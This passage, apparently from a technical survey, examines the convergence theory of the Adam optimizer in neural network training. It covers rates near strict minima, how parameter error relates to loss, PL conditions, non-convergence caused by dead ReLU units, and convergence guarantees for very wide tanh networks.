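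These rates apply to the differential equations. For the algorithm itself with a constant γ, Barakat and Bianchi prove only that, if the runs stay bounded in a probabilistic sense, the share of steps spent away from the critical points becomes small in long runs with small γ. For a version with shrinking learning rates, they prove almost-sure convergence towards the critical points. Both results avoid the offset by letting β1 and β2 approach 1. Ibragimov and Jentzen keep β1 and β2 fixed, as practitioners do, but have to exclude the noise. None of these results covers ordinary mini-batch training with fixed β1 and β2.

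The condition r2 ≤ 4r1 is close to the best possible. Huffman and Cohen (2026), in *Long-Time Behavior of Zero-Noise Mean-Field Adam*, study similar equations without noise, with ε inside the square root. They prove convergence to the set of equilibria when r2 ≤ 4r1(1 + ε/G²), where G bounds the gradient entries. For any rates outside this range, they construct a three-parameter loss on which a solution circles forever. In Adam's settings, r2 ≤ 4r1 becomes 1 − β2 ≤ 4(1 − β1), which all the usual pairs of β1 and β2 easily satisfy.

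The full-batch theorem has no such condition, but it doesn't contradict Huffman and Cohen's result, because they choose the loss after choosing the averaging rates. When the loss, β1 and β2 are fixed and the learning rate shrinks, the averages eventually adjust much faster than the parameters move, and the circling dies out.

Their paper also shows why large networks may not converge at a useful speed, even if every network converges. They treat a very wide two-layer network as a distribution of neurons. In one of their examples, which has N interacting particles in place of neurons, every finite system converges, but the slowest exponential rate near equilibrium falls like 1/N, so doubling the number of particles doubles the time needed.

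### Speed near a strict minimum

Much faster rates hold near a minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. Let μ be the smallest curvature there and L the largest. Their ratio χ = L/μ is the condition number, which is large when the valley is much steeper in one direction than in another. Dereich, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, prove that with exact gradients, suitable settings and a start close enough to the minimum, the distance shrinks per step by a factor arbitrarily close to

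(√χ − 1)/(√χ + 1) for Adam and (χ − 1)/(χ + 1) for RMSprop.

At χ = 100, these factors are 9/11 ≈ 0.818 for Adam and 99/101 ≈ 0.980 for RMSprop. Adam needs about 12 steps to reduce the distance tenfold, and RMSprop needs about 115. Each step multiplies the loss above the minimum by the squares of these factors, about 0.67 for Adam and 0.96 for RMSprop.

Polyak found these two rates in 1964 for gradient descent with and without momentum. As the gradients tend to zero, so does v, and the denominator tends to ε for every parameter. Adam then becomes gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of γ/ε. The theorem therefore shows the benefit of momentum but not of Adam's normalisation, which has disappeared by then.

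The settings it requires are far from the usual ones. For the optimal rate, the learning rate γ must be ε/√(μL), and β1 must be the square of Adam's factor above, or 0.67 at χ = 100. With μ = 0.01, L = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the learning rate is 10⁻⁷. The denominator is close to ε only where the gradient is well below 10⁻⁸, so the fast phase starts within roughly 10⁻⁸ of the minimum. For losses that curve suitably everywhere, Dereich and colleagues also prove convergence from any starting point, but with a smaller learning rate, which makes the guaranteed factor no better than 0.995 at χ = 100.

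With the usual constant γ = 0.001, full-batch Adam would generally not converge to such a minimum. Gradient descent with momentum is stable only if its learning rate is below 2(1 + β1)/((1 − β1)L), which is 38/L for β1 = 0.9. Adam's effective learning rate near the minimum would be γ/ε = 100,000, so it is unstable at any minimum with curvature above 0.00038 in some direction. The learning rate has to shrink, as it does in the full-batch theorem. With γ_n = 0.001/n, the effective learning rate falls below the limit after about 2,600 · L steps.

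Large networks also don't typically have strict minima. In the two-weight example, the curvature is 2(a² + b²) across the valley and zero along it, so χ is infinite. χ is also infinite whenever a network has more parameters than target values and fits them all exactly. With squared error, each target value then contributes curvature in only one direction. A network with a million parameters that fits 600,000 target values, ten for each of 60,000 images, therefore has at least 400,000 flat directions. Language models can have flat directions even without an exact fit. A standard attention layer compares learned vectors called queries and keys, and its output stays the same if all the queries are doubled and all the keys are halved.

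A penalty on large weights can remove flat directions, but the minimum may still be badly conditioned. Adding λ(a² + b²) to the loss of the two-weight network leaves two strict minima, each with χ = (1 − λ)/λ. For λ = 0.0001, χ is about 10,000, and the factors per step become 0.980 for Adam and 0.9998 for RMSprop.

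## Does a small parameter error mean a small training loss, or the reverse?

The parameters can move a long way along the flat directions that slow convergence while the loss hardly changes, but a tiny move in a steep direction can spoil a good fit. Deriving a bound on the loss from a bound on the parameter error therefore requires knowing the curvature and the loss at the target. Bounding the parameter error from the loss is harder, since one can infer little about where the parameters are from a low loss.

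### From distance to loss

Suppose that F is smooth with constant L on a region that contains the parameters θ, the target θ* and the line between them. Applying the descent inequality to both F and −F gives

|F(θ) − F(θ*) − ⟨∇F(θ*), θ − θ*⟩| ≤ (L/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

If θ* is a critical point, the inner product vanishes and

|F(θ) − F(θ*)| ≤ (L/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

If θ* is a critical point, halving the distance between θ and θ* divides the bound on the loss difference by four. Otherwise, the loss can differ from F(θ*) by up to a further ‖∇F(θ*)‖ · ‖θ − θ*‖, and halving the distance only halves this term.

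The linear term matters for Adam because a zero of the Adam vector field is usually not a critical point of the loss. In the running example, the loss is F(θ) = (θ − 0.2)² + 0.16. For β1 = 0, β2 = 0.95 and a batch size of 1, the heuristic expansion gives a zero at 0.185, where the gradient of the loss is −0.03. Moving the parameter by up to 0.001 from that point changes the loss by at most 0.000031, of which the linear term contributes up to 0.00003.

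If the target is the minimiser, the squared conversion applies. For strongly convex losses, Dereich and colleagues bound the typical distance by the sum of an offset term and a scatter term. Squaring that sum and using (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² gives, for M ≥ c_0,

E[F(θ_n)] − F(θ*) ≤ L · c_0² · (1 − β2)²/M² + L · c_β² · γ_n.

A distance of order 1 − β2 thus gives a loss of order (1 − β2)², as in the direct loss bound that Dereich and Jentzen prove for RMSprop. In the running example, raising β2 from 0.95 to 0.999 reduces the loss added by the offset by a factor of 2,500, from 0.000225 to 0.00000009.

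All these inequalities compare F(θ) with F(θ*), which may itself be high. If θ* is the hump of the double well, a critical point with a loss of 1, a small parameter error guarantees a high loss. L = 23 is valid between −1.5 and 1.5, so every x within 0.1 of the hump has a loss of at least 0.885.

The full-batch theorem of Ibragimov and Jentzen has the same limitation, because it measures error from whichever critical point the run approaches. But it also bounds the loss difference directly, which gives a tighter bound than converting the distance. In the earlier example with C = 10, squaring the distance factor of 0.77 gives a factor of 0.59 for the loss, while the direct bound gives 1/14, or about 0.07.

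### A billion coordinates

An error of 0.001 in each of a billion weights adds up to a Euclidean distance of 0.001 · √(10⁹), or about 32. The distance is the same if one weight is off by 32 and all the others are correct. A distance of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 3 · 10⁻⁸ per weight. Whether a run meets a bound on the distance may therefore have little to do with the error in any one weight.

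Developers often store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Rounding a billion weights of about 0.02 in size to this format moves the parameter vector a distance of about 1 but usually has little effect on the model's outputs.

Direction matters as much as dimension. Consider the loss

F(a, b) = 500a² + 0.0005b²,

which has curvature 1,000 in a and 0.001 in b. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from the minimiser, but the loss is 500 at the first and 0.0005 at the second. The conversion with L = 1,000 gives 500 for both, which is exact for (1, 0) and a million times too high for (0, 1).

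The parameter error also depends on the units. If we write the parameter of the running example as θ = 100w, the offset of 0.015 in θ becomes 0.00015 in w. The model and its loss don't change, but the parameter error is 100 times smaller.

Moving a trained network's parameters can also have very different effects depending on the direction. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) trained small networks on MNIST with Adam and squared loss, then constructed directions in which moving the parameters has almost no effect on the outputs for a fixed set of training images. In a network with 64 units per hidden layer, the parameters could typically move about 300 times as far in these directions as in generic ones before the outputs changed by 0.001 (root mean square). In three such networks, these directions also made up nearly all of those in which the loss had no measurable curvature.

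Lanzillotta and Hofmann also bound the change in the loss using the change in the network's outputs. If the network's root-mean-square error is e, an output change of size δ changes the squared loss by at most 2eδ + δ². For e = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is 0.000021. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters or their scale, so it is more useful for judging the loss than a bound based on parameter distance.

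### One function, many parameter vectors

A low loss does not locate the parameters, because many parameter vectors give the same function. Take a network with two hidden units and the activation function max(0, x), known as ReLU:

N(x) = a_1 · max(0, w_1x) + a_2 · max(0, w_2x).

With the first set of weights below, the network outputs 2x for positive x and −3x for negative x. The other three sets give exactly the same outputs.

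| Change | w_1, a_1, w_2, a_2 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, −1, 3 | 0 |
| swap the two units | −1, 3, 1, 2 | 3.2 |
| multiply w_1 by 100, divide a_1 by 100 | 100, 0.02, −1, 3 | 99 |
| multiply w_1 by a million, divide a_1 by a million | 1,000,000, 0.000002, −1, 3 | about a million |

The rescaling works because max(0, sz) = s · max(0, z) for every s > 0. If the unit has a bias, the rescaling must also multiply the bias by s.

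Swapping units works for any activation function that all units in a layer share. A layer of 16 different units has 16! orderings, about 21 trillion. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys other weight changes that leave a network's outputs the same. One flips the signs of all weights into and out of a unit in a tanh network. Another multiplies the query weights in a standard attention layer by any invertible matrix and compensates in the key weights. For queries and keys with 64 entries, this matrix contains 4,096 freely adjustable numbers per attention head.

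A penalty on the squared weights removes the freedom to rescale, because the penalty is lowest for the version with the smallest sum of squares. The permutations remain, because they leave that sum unchanged.

The loss that a parameter error of a given size can cause also depends on which of several equivalent parameter vectors is the target, even when all of them are optimal. The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² fits perfectly at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01), which are rescalings of each other and represent the same function. Adding 0.01 to b raises the loss to 0.0001 at the first point and to 1 at the second.

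### Losses without a minimiser

Some losses have no minimiser. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) tends to 0 as w grows but never reaches it. The loss is 0.0067 at w = 5, 0.000045 at w = 10 and 0.000000002 at w = 20. A loss below 0.01 means that w is greater than 4.6, but it sets no upper limit on w.

*Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness* (Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad, 2026) proves that full-batch Adam drives the loss of logistic regression to zero when a linear classifier can separate the training data. As the loss approaches zero, the parameters move arbitrarily far from their starting point. Parameter error is undefined in this case because no finite parameters minimize the loss.

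### Conditions that restore the link

Strong convexity with constant c restores the link completely. Putting the minimiser θ* in place of x in its definition gives

F(θ) − F(θ*) ≥ (c/2)‖θ − θ*‖².

If the excess loss is u, the distance to the minimiser is therefore at most √(2u/c). In the quadratic example above, c = 0.001, so a loss of 0.0005 guarantees a distance of at most 1, though the actual distance can be as small as 0.001.

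Adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the logistic loss also makes it strongly convex, with c = λ. For λ = 0.0001, the minimiser is at about w = 7.2. But the resulting bound on parameter error is weak, since an excess loss of 0.0001 guarantees only that w is within 1.4 of the minimiser.

If a loss has many minimisers, the PL inequality, u ≤ P‖∇F‖², is enough to bound the distance to the nearest one. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) proves this by following gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. By the same kind of path-length argument as above, the path to a minimiser has length at most 2√(Pu), so the nearest minimiser is at most that far away.

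In the two-weight network, the PL inequality holds with P = 1/4 wherever ab ≥ 1/2. A loss of 0.0001 therefore puts the weights within 0.01 of the curve ab = 1, but they can be anywhere along it. The inequality also does not guarantee that every step reduces the distance to a minimiser. *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026) describes a two-parameter loss that satisfies the inequality even though its downhill direction can point away from the minimiser.

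A weaker condition than the PL inequality is enough to bound the distance to the nearest minimizer. The double well (x² − 1)² violates the PL inequality at x = 0, but it is never less than (|x| − 1)², the squared distance to the nearer of 1 and −1, so a loss of 0.0001 still puts x within 0.01 of one of them. Karimi and colleagues call this kind of lower bound quadratic growth. It allows critical points with a high loss, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a low loss.

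Logistic regression can also violate the PL inequality when a minimiser exists. Two examples with the same input and opposite labels give the loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) + ln(1 + e^w), which is lowest at w = 0. No single P works everywhere, because the loss keeps growing away from 0 while its slope never exceeds 1. *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Sontag, 2026) studies a weaker condition that covers a standard form of logistic regression. It requires the gradient norm to be at least a multiple of √u only when u is small, which is enough to bound the distance once the loss is low. This weaker condition also fails on separable data, because the slope shrinks like u and the path to the infimum is infinitely long.

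### Which conditions can hold for networks

Strong convexity fails for networks because hidden units can be permuted, and the PL inequality cannot hold everywhere either. Karimi and colleagues point out that standard networks have critical points that are not global minima, which the inequality rules out. A second reason follows from *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026), which proves that if an infinitely differentiable loss satisfies the inequality everywhere, its minimisers form one connected set, and that this set is a single point if it is bounded. A penalty on the squared weights keeps the set bounded, so the loss would have only one minimiser. Permuting hidden units turns one minimiser into another, so all the units in a layer would have to be identical.

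A local version is more plausible. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2023) shows that for twice continuously differentiable losses, the PL inequality and quadratic growth are equivalent near a minimum. Both hold if the minimisers form a smooth surface and the loss curves upwards in every direction at right angles to it.

Networks with more units than they need can violate this condition. If the two-weight network should output 0, its loss is (ab)², and the minimisers are the lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At (0.1, 0.1) the loss is 0.0001, but the nearest minimiser is 0.1 away, ten times as far as in the earlier example. The KL inequality still implies that, near a minimiser of any analytic loss, the distance to the set of minimisers is at most a constant times u^(1−α). At the origin α = 3/4, so reducing the loss by a factor of 10,000 reduces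 this bound only tenfold.

For squared loss, there is also a way to prove a local PL inequality away from the minimisers. Let e be the vector of the network's errors on all target values, let F = ‖e‖²/2, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Then ∇F = Jᵀe, and therefore

‖∇F‖² = eᵀJJᵀe ≥ 2λF,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, a matrix known as the neural tangent kernel. The PL inequality holds with P = 1/(2λ) wherever λ stays above zero. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) explains why this works in very wide networks: on a fixed ball around the random starting point, their outputs are almost linear in the parameters, so J hardly changes.

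*From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) gives a version for networks of finite width. If λ starts at λ_0 and the kernel changes by at most K per unit of distance, the inequality holds within any radius r below λ_0/K, with λ_0 − Kr in place of λ. The paper assumes but does not prove that the training run stays within this region.

The eigenvalue λ can be positive only if the network has at least as many parameters as target values, so this argument does not cover a language model trained on more tokens than it has parameters. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) adds that networks whose kernel barely changes learn features poorly and generalise substantially worse. Karimi and colleagues cite later work that relaxes the requirements of large width, an exact fit and squared loss, but they warn that the PL constant can be extremely small. P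 is then huge, and the bound allows parameters with a very low loss to be far from the nearest minimiser.

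## Can Adam be shown to reach a low training loss on a neural network?

The PL inequality implies a low loss only if a run stays where the inequality holds, and for most networks nobody has proved that it does. On ReLU networks, Adam can get stuck above the lowest possible loss, and for some architectures this is almost certain. On very wide tanh networks, Adam provably drives the training loss to zero. The outcome depends mostly on whether the network has more units than it needs to fit its training data exactly.

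### Units that never learn

Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, consider fully connected networks of any fixed size with at least one hidden layer. They prove that, with positive probability, the loss stays above its lowest possible value by some positive amount throughout the run. The basic version of the theorem makes these assumptions:

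- The activation function is constant on some interval but not everywhere. ReLU qualifies because it is zero for all negative inputs.
- All weights and biases start as independent draws from one normal distribution.
- The inputs are bounded, and the best prediction of the target depends on the input.
- The loss is the mean squared error.

The result holds for any learning rates and batch sizes, and it also covers SGD, RMSprop and AMSGrad. Dereich and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to the shape of the loss rather than to Adam.

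The cause is an inactive, or "dead", hidden unit. A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x + b) from its input x. If w·x + b is negative for every training input, the unit always outputs zero, and small changes to w and b don't change that output. The derivatives of the loss with respect to w and b are therefore zero. The derivative with respect to the unit's outgoing weight is also zero, because that weight multiplies an output of zero. Adam usually makes up for small gradients by dividing by their size, but here the gradient averages m and v both stay at zero, and the step is 0/(0 + ε) = 0.

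Take three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1, with targets 1, 0 and 1, and a network with two hidden units:

N(x) = a_1 · max(0, w_1x + b_1) + a_2 · max(0, w_2x + b_2) + c.

This network can fit the data exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But suppose the second unit starts with w_2 = 0.5 and b_2 = −1. Then w_2x + b_2 is −1.5, −1 and −0.5 on the three data points, so the unit is dead and stays dead. With only one working unit, N can rise or fall as x increases but not both, and the lowest mean squared error it can reach is 1/6.

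If w and b are standard normal, a unit starts dead when b < −|w|, which has probability 1/4. At least one of the two units is dead in 7 out of 16 runs. Both are dead in 1 run out of 16, in which case the network outputs the same number for every input and the loss cannot fall below 2/9.

The proof by Do and colleagues uses the more extreme case in which a whole layer is dead. A single dead unit in a later layer can revive when training changes the layers before it. But if the whole layer is dead, no gradient reaches the earlier layers, so they never change and the layer stays dead. The theorem guarantees only a positive probability, which can be very small. For one hidden layer of 16 units in the setting above, all units start dead with probability 4^(−16), or about 2 · 10⁻¹⁰.

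The theorem does not cover weight decay, because it applies only to optimisers that leave a parameter unchanged if all its gradients have been zero. Weight decay would not necessarily revive a dead unit, though, because if AdamW shrinks the unit's weights and bias by the same factor, w·x + b keeps its sign.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU have no flat interval, so the argument does not apply to them. At an input of −5, the slope of GELU is about −7 · 10⁻⁶. SGD would barely change the parameters of a unit with this input. But if the other factors in the gradient are of ordinary size, the gradient is far above the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, so Adam could change them by nearly γ per step.

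### Very deep and very wide networks

Failure becomes likely in networks that are deep and extremely narrow. After the first hidden layer, every layer receives outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. A layer whose weights and biases are all negative is therefore dead. With l units per layer, this involves l² weights and l biases, so under a symmetric initialisation it has probability 2^(−l(l+1)). The probability that at least one of k such layers is dead is at least

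1 − (1 − 2^(−l(l+1)))^k.

For l = 2, this reaches one half at about 44 layers. For l = 4, it takes about 730,000 layers, so the result has little bearing on networks of ordinary width. Many deep networks also have connections that skip layers, which a dead layer would not block. *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020) had already used dead layers to prove that SGD fails on deep, narrow networks unless the number of random restarts grows fast enough.

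Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, prove that as the first hidden layer of a ReLU network gets wider, the probability that Adam fails to converge to a global minimizer tends to 1 exponentially fast. They assume that the training inputs are all different and that no choice of parameters gives a loss of zero.

Their proof needs only three dead units in the first layer. If the network cannot fit the data exactly, its output is wrong for at least one training example. In a network with one hidden layer, three spare units could correct that error without affecting the other examples, because together they can form a narrow spike:

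[max(0, s + r) − 2 · max(0, s) + max(0, s − r)] / r.

This function is 1 at s = 0 and 0 wherever |s| ≥ r. The lowest possible loss of a network with three dead units is therefore higher than that of the full network. In a wide layer, three or more units are almost certain to start dead.

The assumption about zero loss is strict, because a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit N distinct inputs exactly with N − 1 units. The theorem can therefore hold for ever wider networks only if the dataset grows as well. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) proves a similar result for one hidden layer and the expected loss over a continuous range of inputs. In that setting, no such network can fit even x² exactly, because its output is piecewise linear.

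The probability that a unit starts dead also falls quickly with the number of inputs. If each input ranges over [−1, 1] and all parameters are standard normal, the probability is 0.25 for one input, 0.11 for two and less than 0.00001 for ten. With ten inputs, the first layer would need several hundred thousand units to have three dead ones on average. Units that are dead on a finite training set but not on the whole input range are more common. The theorem also requires the initial biases to be random and not much smaller than the weights. If all biases start at zero, as they do in many training programs, no unit in the first layer is dead on the whole range.

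### How much the failure costs

A proof that Adam misses the lowest loss does not establish that it misses by much. Suppose that the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], the target is x², and the network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. With an even number k of working units, the best fit consists of k + 1 straight pieces of equal width, and its mean squared error is

4 / (45(k + 1)⁴).

The lowest possible loss is about 8.5 · 10⁻¹⁰ with all 100 units and about 2.5 · 10⁻⁹ if 24 units start dead, which is typical here. At least one unit starts dead with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰⁰, so Adam is practically certain to miss the lowest loss, but 24 dead units raise the loss it can reach by less than 2 · 10⁻⁹. Adam may still get stuck at a much higher loss for other reasons.

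Jentzen and Riekert, like Do and colleagues in their 2024 paper, stress that their results do not rule out a low training loss. Training may well reach local minima whose loss approaches the lowest value as the network grows. A dead layer is much more harmful than ending at such a minimum, because the network then cannot do better than predicting a constant.

### Wide networks that reach zero loss

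Dead units need not matter in a network wide enough for its other units to fit the data exactly. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) proves that sufficiently wide deep ReLU networks can be trained to reach zero training error if the data are not degenerate. For example, zero error is impossible if two identical inputs have different labels.

Extending such proofs to Adam is harder because of its momentum and noisy denominator. *Convergence of Adam in Deep ReLU Networks via Directional Complexity* (2025) concludes that Adam converges exponentially fast to a global minimiser, but assumes the PL inequality. A ReLU network with a dead layer violates that inequality once its output has settled at the best constant, because the gradient is zero while the loss is above its minimum.

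Gao (2026), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, proves what is needed instead of assuming it, for networks with one hidden layer of h tanh units. The output is

f(x) = (1/√h) · [a_1 · tanh(w_1·x̃) + … + a_h · tanh(w_h·x̃)],

where x̃ is the input with a constant entry added for the bias, divided by √2. Training adjusts both layers. The inner weights start as standard normal draws, and each outer weight a_r starts at 1 or −1. There are N training examples with distinct inputs of length at most 1 and targets between −1 and 1. The loss F is half the mean squared error.

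The learning rate and ε both shrink as the network gets wider. Gao sets ε = ε̄/√h and γ = η̄ε, where ε̄ must exceed a certain constant and η̄ can be at most a constant times 1 − β1. Let λ0 be a positive number that depends on the training inputs and is explained below. If h is at least of order

log(N/δ)/λ0 + log(2/δ)/λ0²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the initialisation, full-batch Adam satisfies

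F(θ_n) ≤ (1 − c · η̄ · λ0)^n · F(θ_0)

for every n, where c > 0 is a universal constant. The parameters also converge to a point with zero loss. The decay factors β1 and β2 can take any fixed values in [0, 1).

### Why the loss keeps falling

The proof starts from the local PL inequality of the previous section, ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2λF, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel K = JJᵀ and J contains the derivatives of the prediction errors, each divided by √N. The expected value of K at initialisation has smallest eigenvalue λ0, which Gao proves is positive for tanh units and distinct inputs. In a wide network, K is an average over many independent units, so λ is very likely to be at least 3λ0/4 at the start of training.

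Next, the proof shows that λ cannot fall much while the parameters stay near their starting point. Each unit's contribution to the output is scaled by 1/√h, so moving the parameters by a distance r changes J by at most a constant times r/√h. λ therefore stays above λ0/4 within a radius proportional to √(hλ0), as long as the outer weights stay bounded.

Within this region, the loss would fall steadily if Adam followed the current gradient. Momentum also contains old gradients, so Gao tracks the combined quantity

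F(θ_n) + (4η̄/(1 − β1)) · ‖m̂_{n+1} − ∇F(θ_n)‖².

Such a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, can fall at every step even when the loss briefly rises. Here it is multiplied by 1 − cη̄λ0 at each step. Bias correction makes m̂_1 equal to the first gradient, so the second term starts at zero.

Because the loss shrinks exponentially, the steps do too, and the whole path has length at most a constant times √(F(θ_0)/λ0). This bound does not depend on the width h, whereas the safe radius grows like √h. Once h exceeds a constant times F(θ_0)/λ0², the path is too short to leave the region, which explains the 1/λ0² term in the width condition. The path is short only if the run stays in the region, so Gao argues by induction. If the run has stayed inside up to some step, the loss has fallen as claimed so far, and the next step is too short to leave.

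The required width is still very large. The eigenvalue bound λ0 cannot exceed the smallest diagonal entry of the matrix, which is at most 1/N here, so 1/λ0² is at least N². For 1,000 examples, the required width is therefore about a million hidden units, before counting the logarithm and the unknown constant. If two inputs nearly coincide, λ0 is much smaller and the required width is much larger.

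Earlier proofs required even more units. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) cites one for gradient descent that requires on the order of N⁶/λ⁴ units, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. If that matrix is not divided by N, λ corresponds to Nλ0 and is at most about 1, so N = 1,000 examples would require at least 10¹⁸ units.

### Mini-batches and vanishing noise

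For mini-batches, Gao draws each batch of M examples without replacement, independently of earlier batches. The effect of the batch size enters through

ρ = 1 + (N − M) / (M(N − 1)λ0).

Near the starting point, the variance of the mini-batch gradient is at most a constant times (ρ − 1)‖∇F‖². In this setting λ0 cannot exceed 1/N, so with N = 1,000, ρ is at least 1,001 for M = 1, 31 for M = 32 and 1 for the full batch.

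The theorem requires 1 − β2 to be at most a constant times

(1 − β1) / (ρ · log(ρ/((1 − β1)λ0δ))),

and η̄ to be proportional to 1 − β2. The width and ε̄ must also be larger than before, by factors of order 1/δ and 1/√δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the run then stays in the safe region and converges to zero loss. The expected loss, counting only such runs, falls by a factor of 1 − cη̄λ0 per step, apart from a constant factor at the start.

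The table gives the resulting values for N = 1,000, λ0 = 0.001, β1 = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

| M | ρ | Largest 1 − β2 | Steps to reduce the loss bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 0.000005 | 420 million |
| 32 | 31 | 0.0002 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | no limit | 23,000 |

At a batch size of 32, the usual β2 = 0.999 is too small to meet this condition. But the condition is far less strict than the threshold of Zhang and colleagues, which requires 1 − β2 to be below about 4 · 10⁻⁸ for the same batch size and settings.

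The learning rate and decay factors can stay fixed throughout the run. Adam with noisy gradients and fixed settings generally settles away from the minimiser or keeps fluctuating, but here the noise disappears at zero loss. For squared error, the gradient on one example is the prediction error times the derivative of the network's output. If the network predicts every target exactly, all these gradients are zero, whichever examples the batch contains. Adam's average update is then zero at the minimiser, so Adam does not settle away from it, and the fluctuations shrink along with the loss.

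This depends on the network fitting every training example exactly. If two identical inputs had targets 0 and 1, the best prediction would be 0.5, and the two examples would still produce gradients of opposite sign there, so the noise would remain however long training lasted.

### How much of Adam is left

The theorem keeps Adam's update rule but chooses ε so large that the denominator adapts the step sizes very little. A gradient entry in this network is at most of order √F/√h. In the full-batch proof, √v̂ never exceeds ε when ε̄ is above the required constant, so the denominator √v̂ + ε stays between ε and 2ε. For N = 1,000, λ0 = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the smallest permitted values are h ≈ 3 million and ε ≈ 0.001, again with all constants set to 1. This ε is 100,000 times the usual 10⁻⁸.

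Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of ε and 0.1ε. If the ε in Adam's denominator were negligible, Adam would move both by about γ per step. In Gao's setting, it moves them by 0.5γ and 0.09γ, a ratio of about 5.5, compared with 10 for gradient descent. This difference between the ratios disappears as the loss falls, because Adam then becomes gradient descent with momentum, as it does near a strict minimum.

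The theorem shows no advantage over SGD, as Gao acknowledges. For SGD, the same kind of argument gives a decrease per step of order λ0/ρ. For Adam, this decrease is multiplied by 1 − β1 and divided by a logarithmic factor. Momentum therefore only weakens the bound, and with β1 = 0.9 Adam's guaranteed convergence is at least ten times slower than SGD's.

Each unit moves by at most a constant times √F(θ_0)/(λ0√h), which tends to zero as the network gets wider, so the network fits the data by combining features already present at initialisation. *A Recipe for Global Convergence Guarantee in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that many networks in real applications train beyond this regime.

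Gao proves similar theorems for physics-informed networks, which are trained to solve a differential equation by reducing the error in the equation at chosen points. The theorems cover Poisson's equation with given boundary values. The equation's second derivatives make the width condition stricter by powers of the input dimension. Zero loss at the chosen points does not guarantee that the network solves the equation between them.

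### Why the two kinds of theorem agree

| Result | Network | Lowest possible loss | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues, 2025 | any fixed fully connected ReLU network | zero or positive | loss stays above its lowest value | positive, possibly minute |
| Do and colleagues, 2024 | ReLU, with a widening first layer | positive | loss stays above its lowest value | tends to 1 |
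| Gao | one very wide layer of tanh units | zero | loss tends to zero | at least 1 − δ |

The results are compatible mainly because they apply to different cases. The 2024 theorem applies only when an exact fit is impossible, so every working unit is useful and losing a few raises the lowest loss the network can reach. Gao's theorem applies only when the network is far wider than an exact fit requires, so losing a few units doesn't raise that loss. The activation functions also differ, but this matters less because wide ReLU networks can reach zero error too.

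In the example with three training points, dead units prevent an exact fit in 7 out of 16 runs when the network has two ReLU units. With ten units, they prevent it only if at least nine start dead, which has a probability of about 0.00003. This probability is small but still positive, which also explains how the 2025 theorem can hold for every ReLU network, including very wide ones. A positive probability of failure is compatible with success in at least a share 1 − δ of runs if that probability is at most δ.

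Some networks, including most language models, fall between these cases because they cannot fit their data exactly but still reach a useful loss. Gao's theorem does not cover these networks, and the non-convergence theorems do not show how close they get to their lowest possible loss. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) compares Adam and SGD experimentally in overparameterised and underparameterised regimes. In the overparameterised regime, SGD was slower than Adam but also reached a training loss near zero. In the underparameterised regime, which resembles the training of language models, Adam consistently reached a lower loss than SGD.

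## What do the guarantees tell someone who studies a trained model?

Someone who has a trained model and its training data can measure the loss and, with more computation, the full gradient. An upper bound from a convergence theorem adds little to those measurements. The theory would be more useful for questions that are harder to settle by measurement, such as whether further training would change the model much, or which of many low-loss solutions Adam tends to reach. How much it helps depends on how closely real training matches the theorems' assumptions, and on how much one can learn about a model's behaviour from its training loss.

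### Training settings and limit theorems

Many of the theorems above describe what happens as the number of steps grows without limit and the learning rate tends to zero. Real schedules stop well before that. Dereich and colleagues list settings for prominent language models, and all but one of the schedules with a stated final learning rate end at between 1% and 10% of the peak. The other ends at the peak. One could continue any finite schedule in a way that satisfies the theorems' assumptions or in a way that violates them, so a theorem about the limit alone implies nothing about the parameters after, say, 50,000 steps. Conclusions about those parameters require a bound that holds at each step and has known constants, and most of the constants worked out above are far too large to be informative.

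Eight of the ten settings in the same list that include β2 use 0.95, so v averages over roughly the last 20 steps. The theorems that guarantee the gradient goes to zero despite persistent noise generally need v to average over far more steps.

Weight decay changes where a run can settle. AdamW can come to rest only where its shrinkage of each parameter, γλθ per step, balances Adam's usual update on average. Let G be the partial derivative of F with respect to one parameter, and let s be the standard deviation of its mini-batch gradient. When noise dominates, Adam's average update per unit of learning rate is about −G/s, so the balance is at

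G ≈ −λsθ

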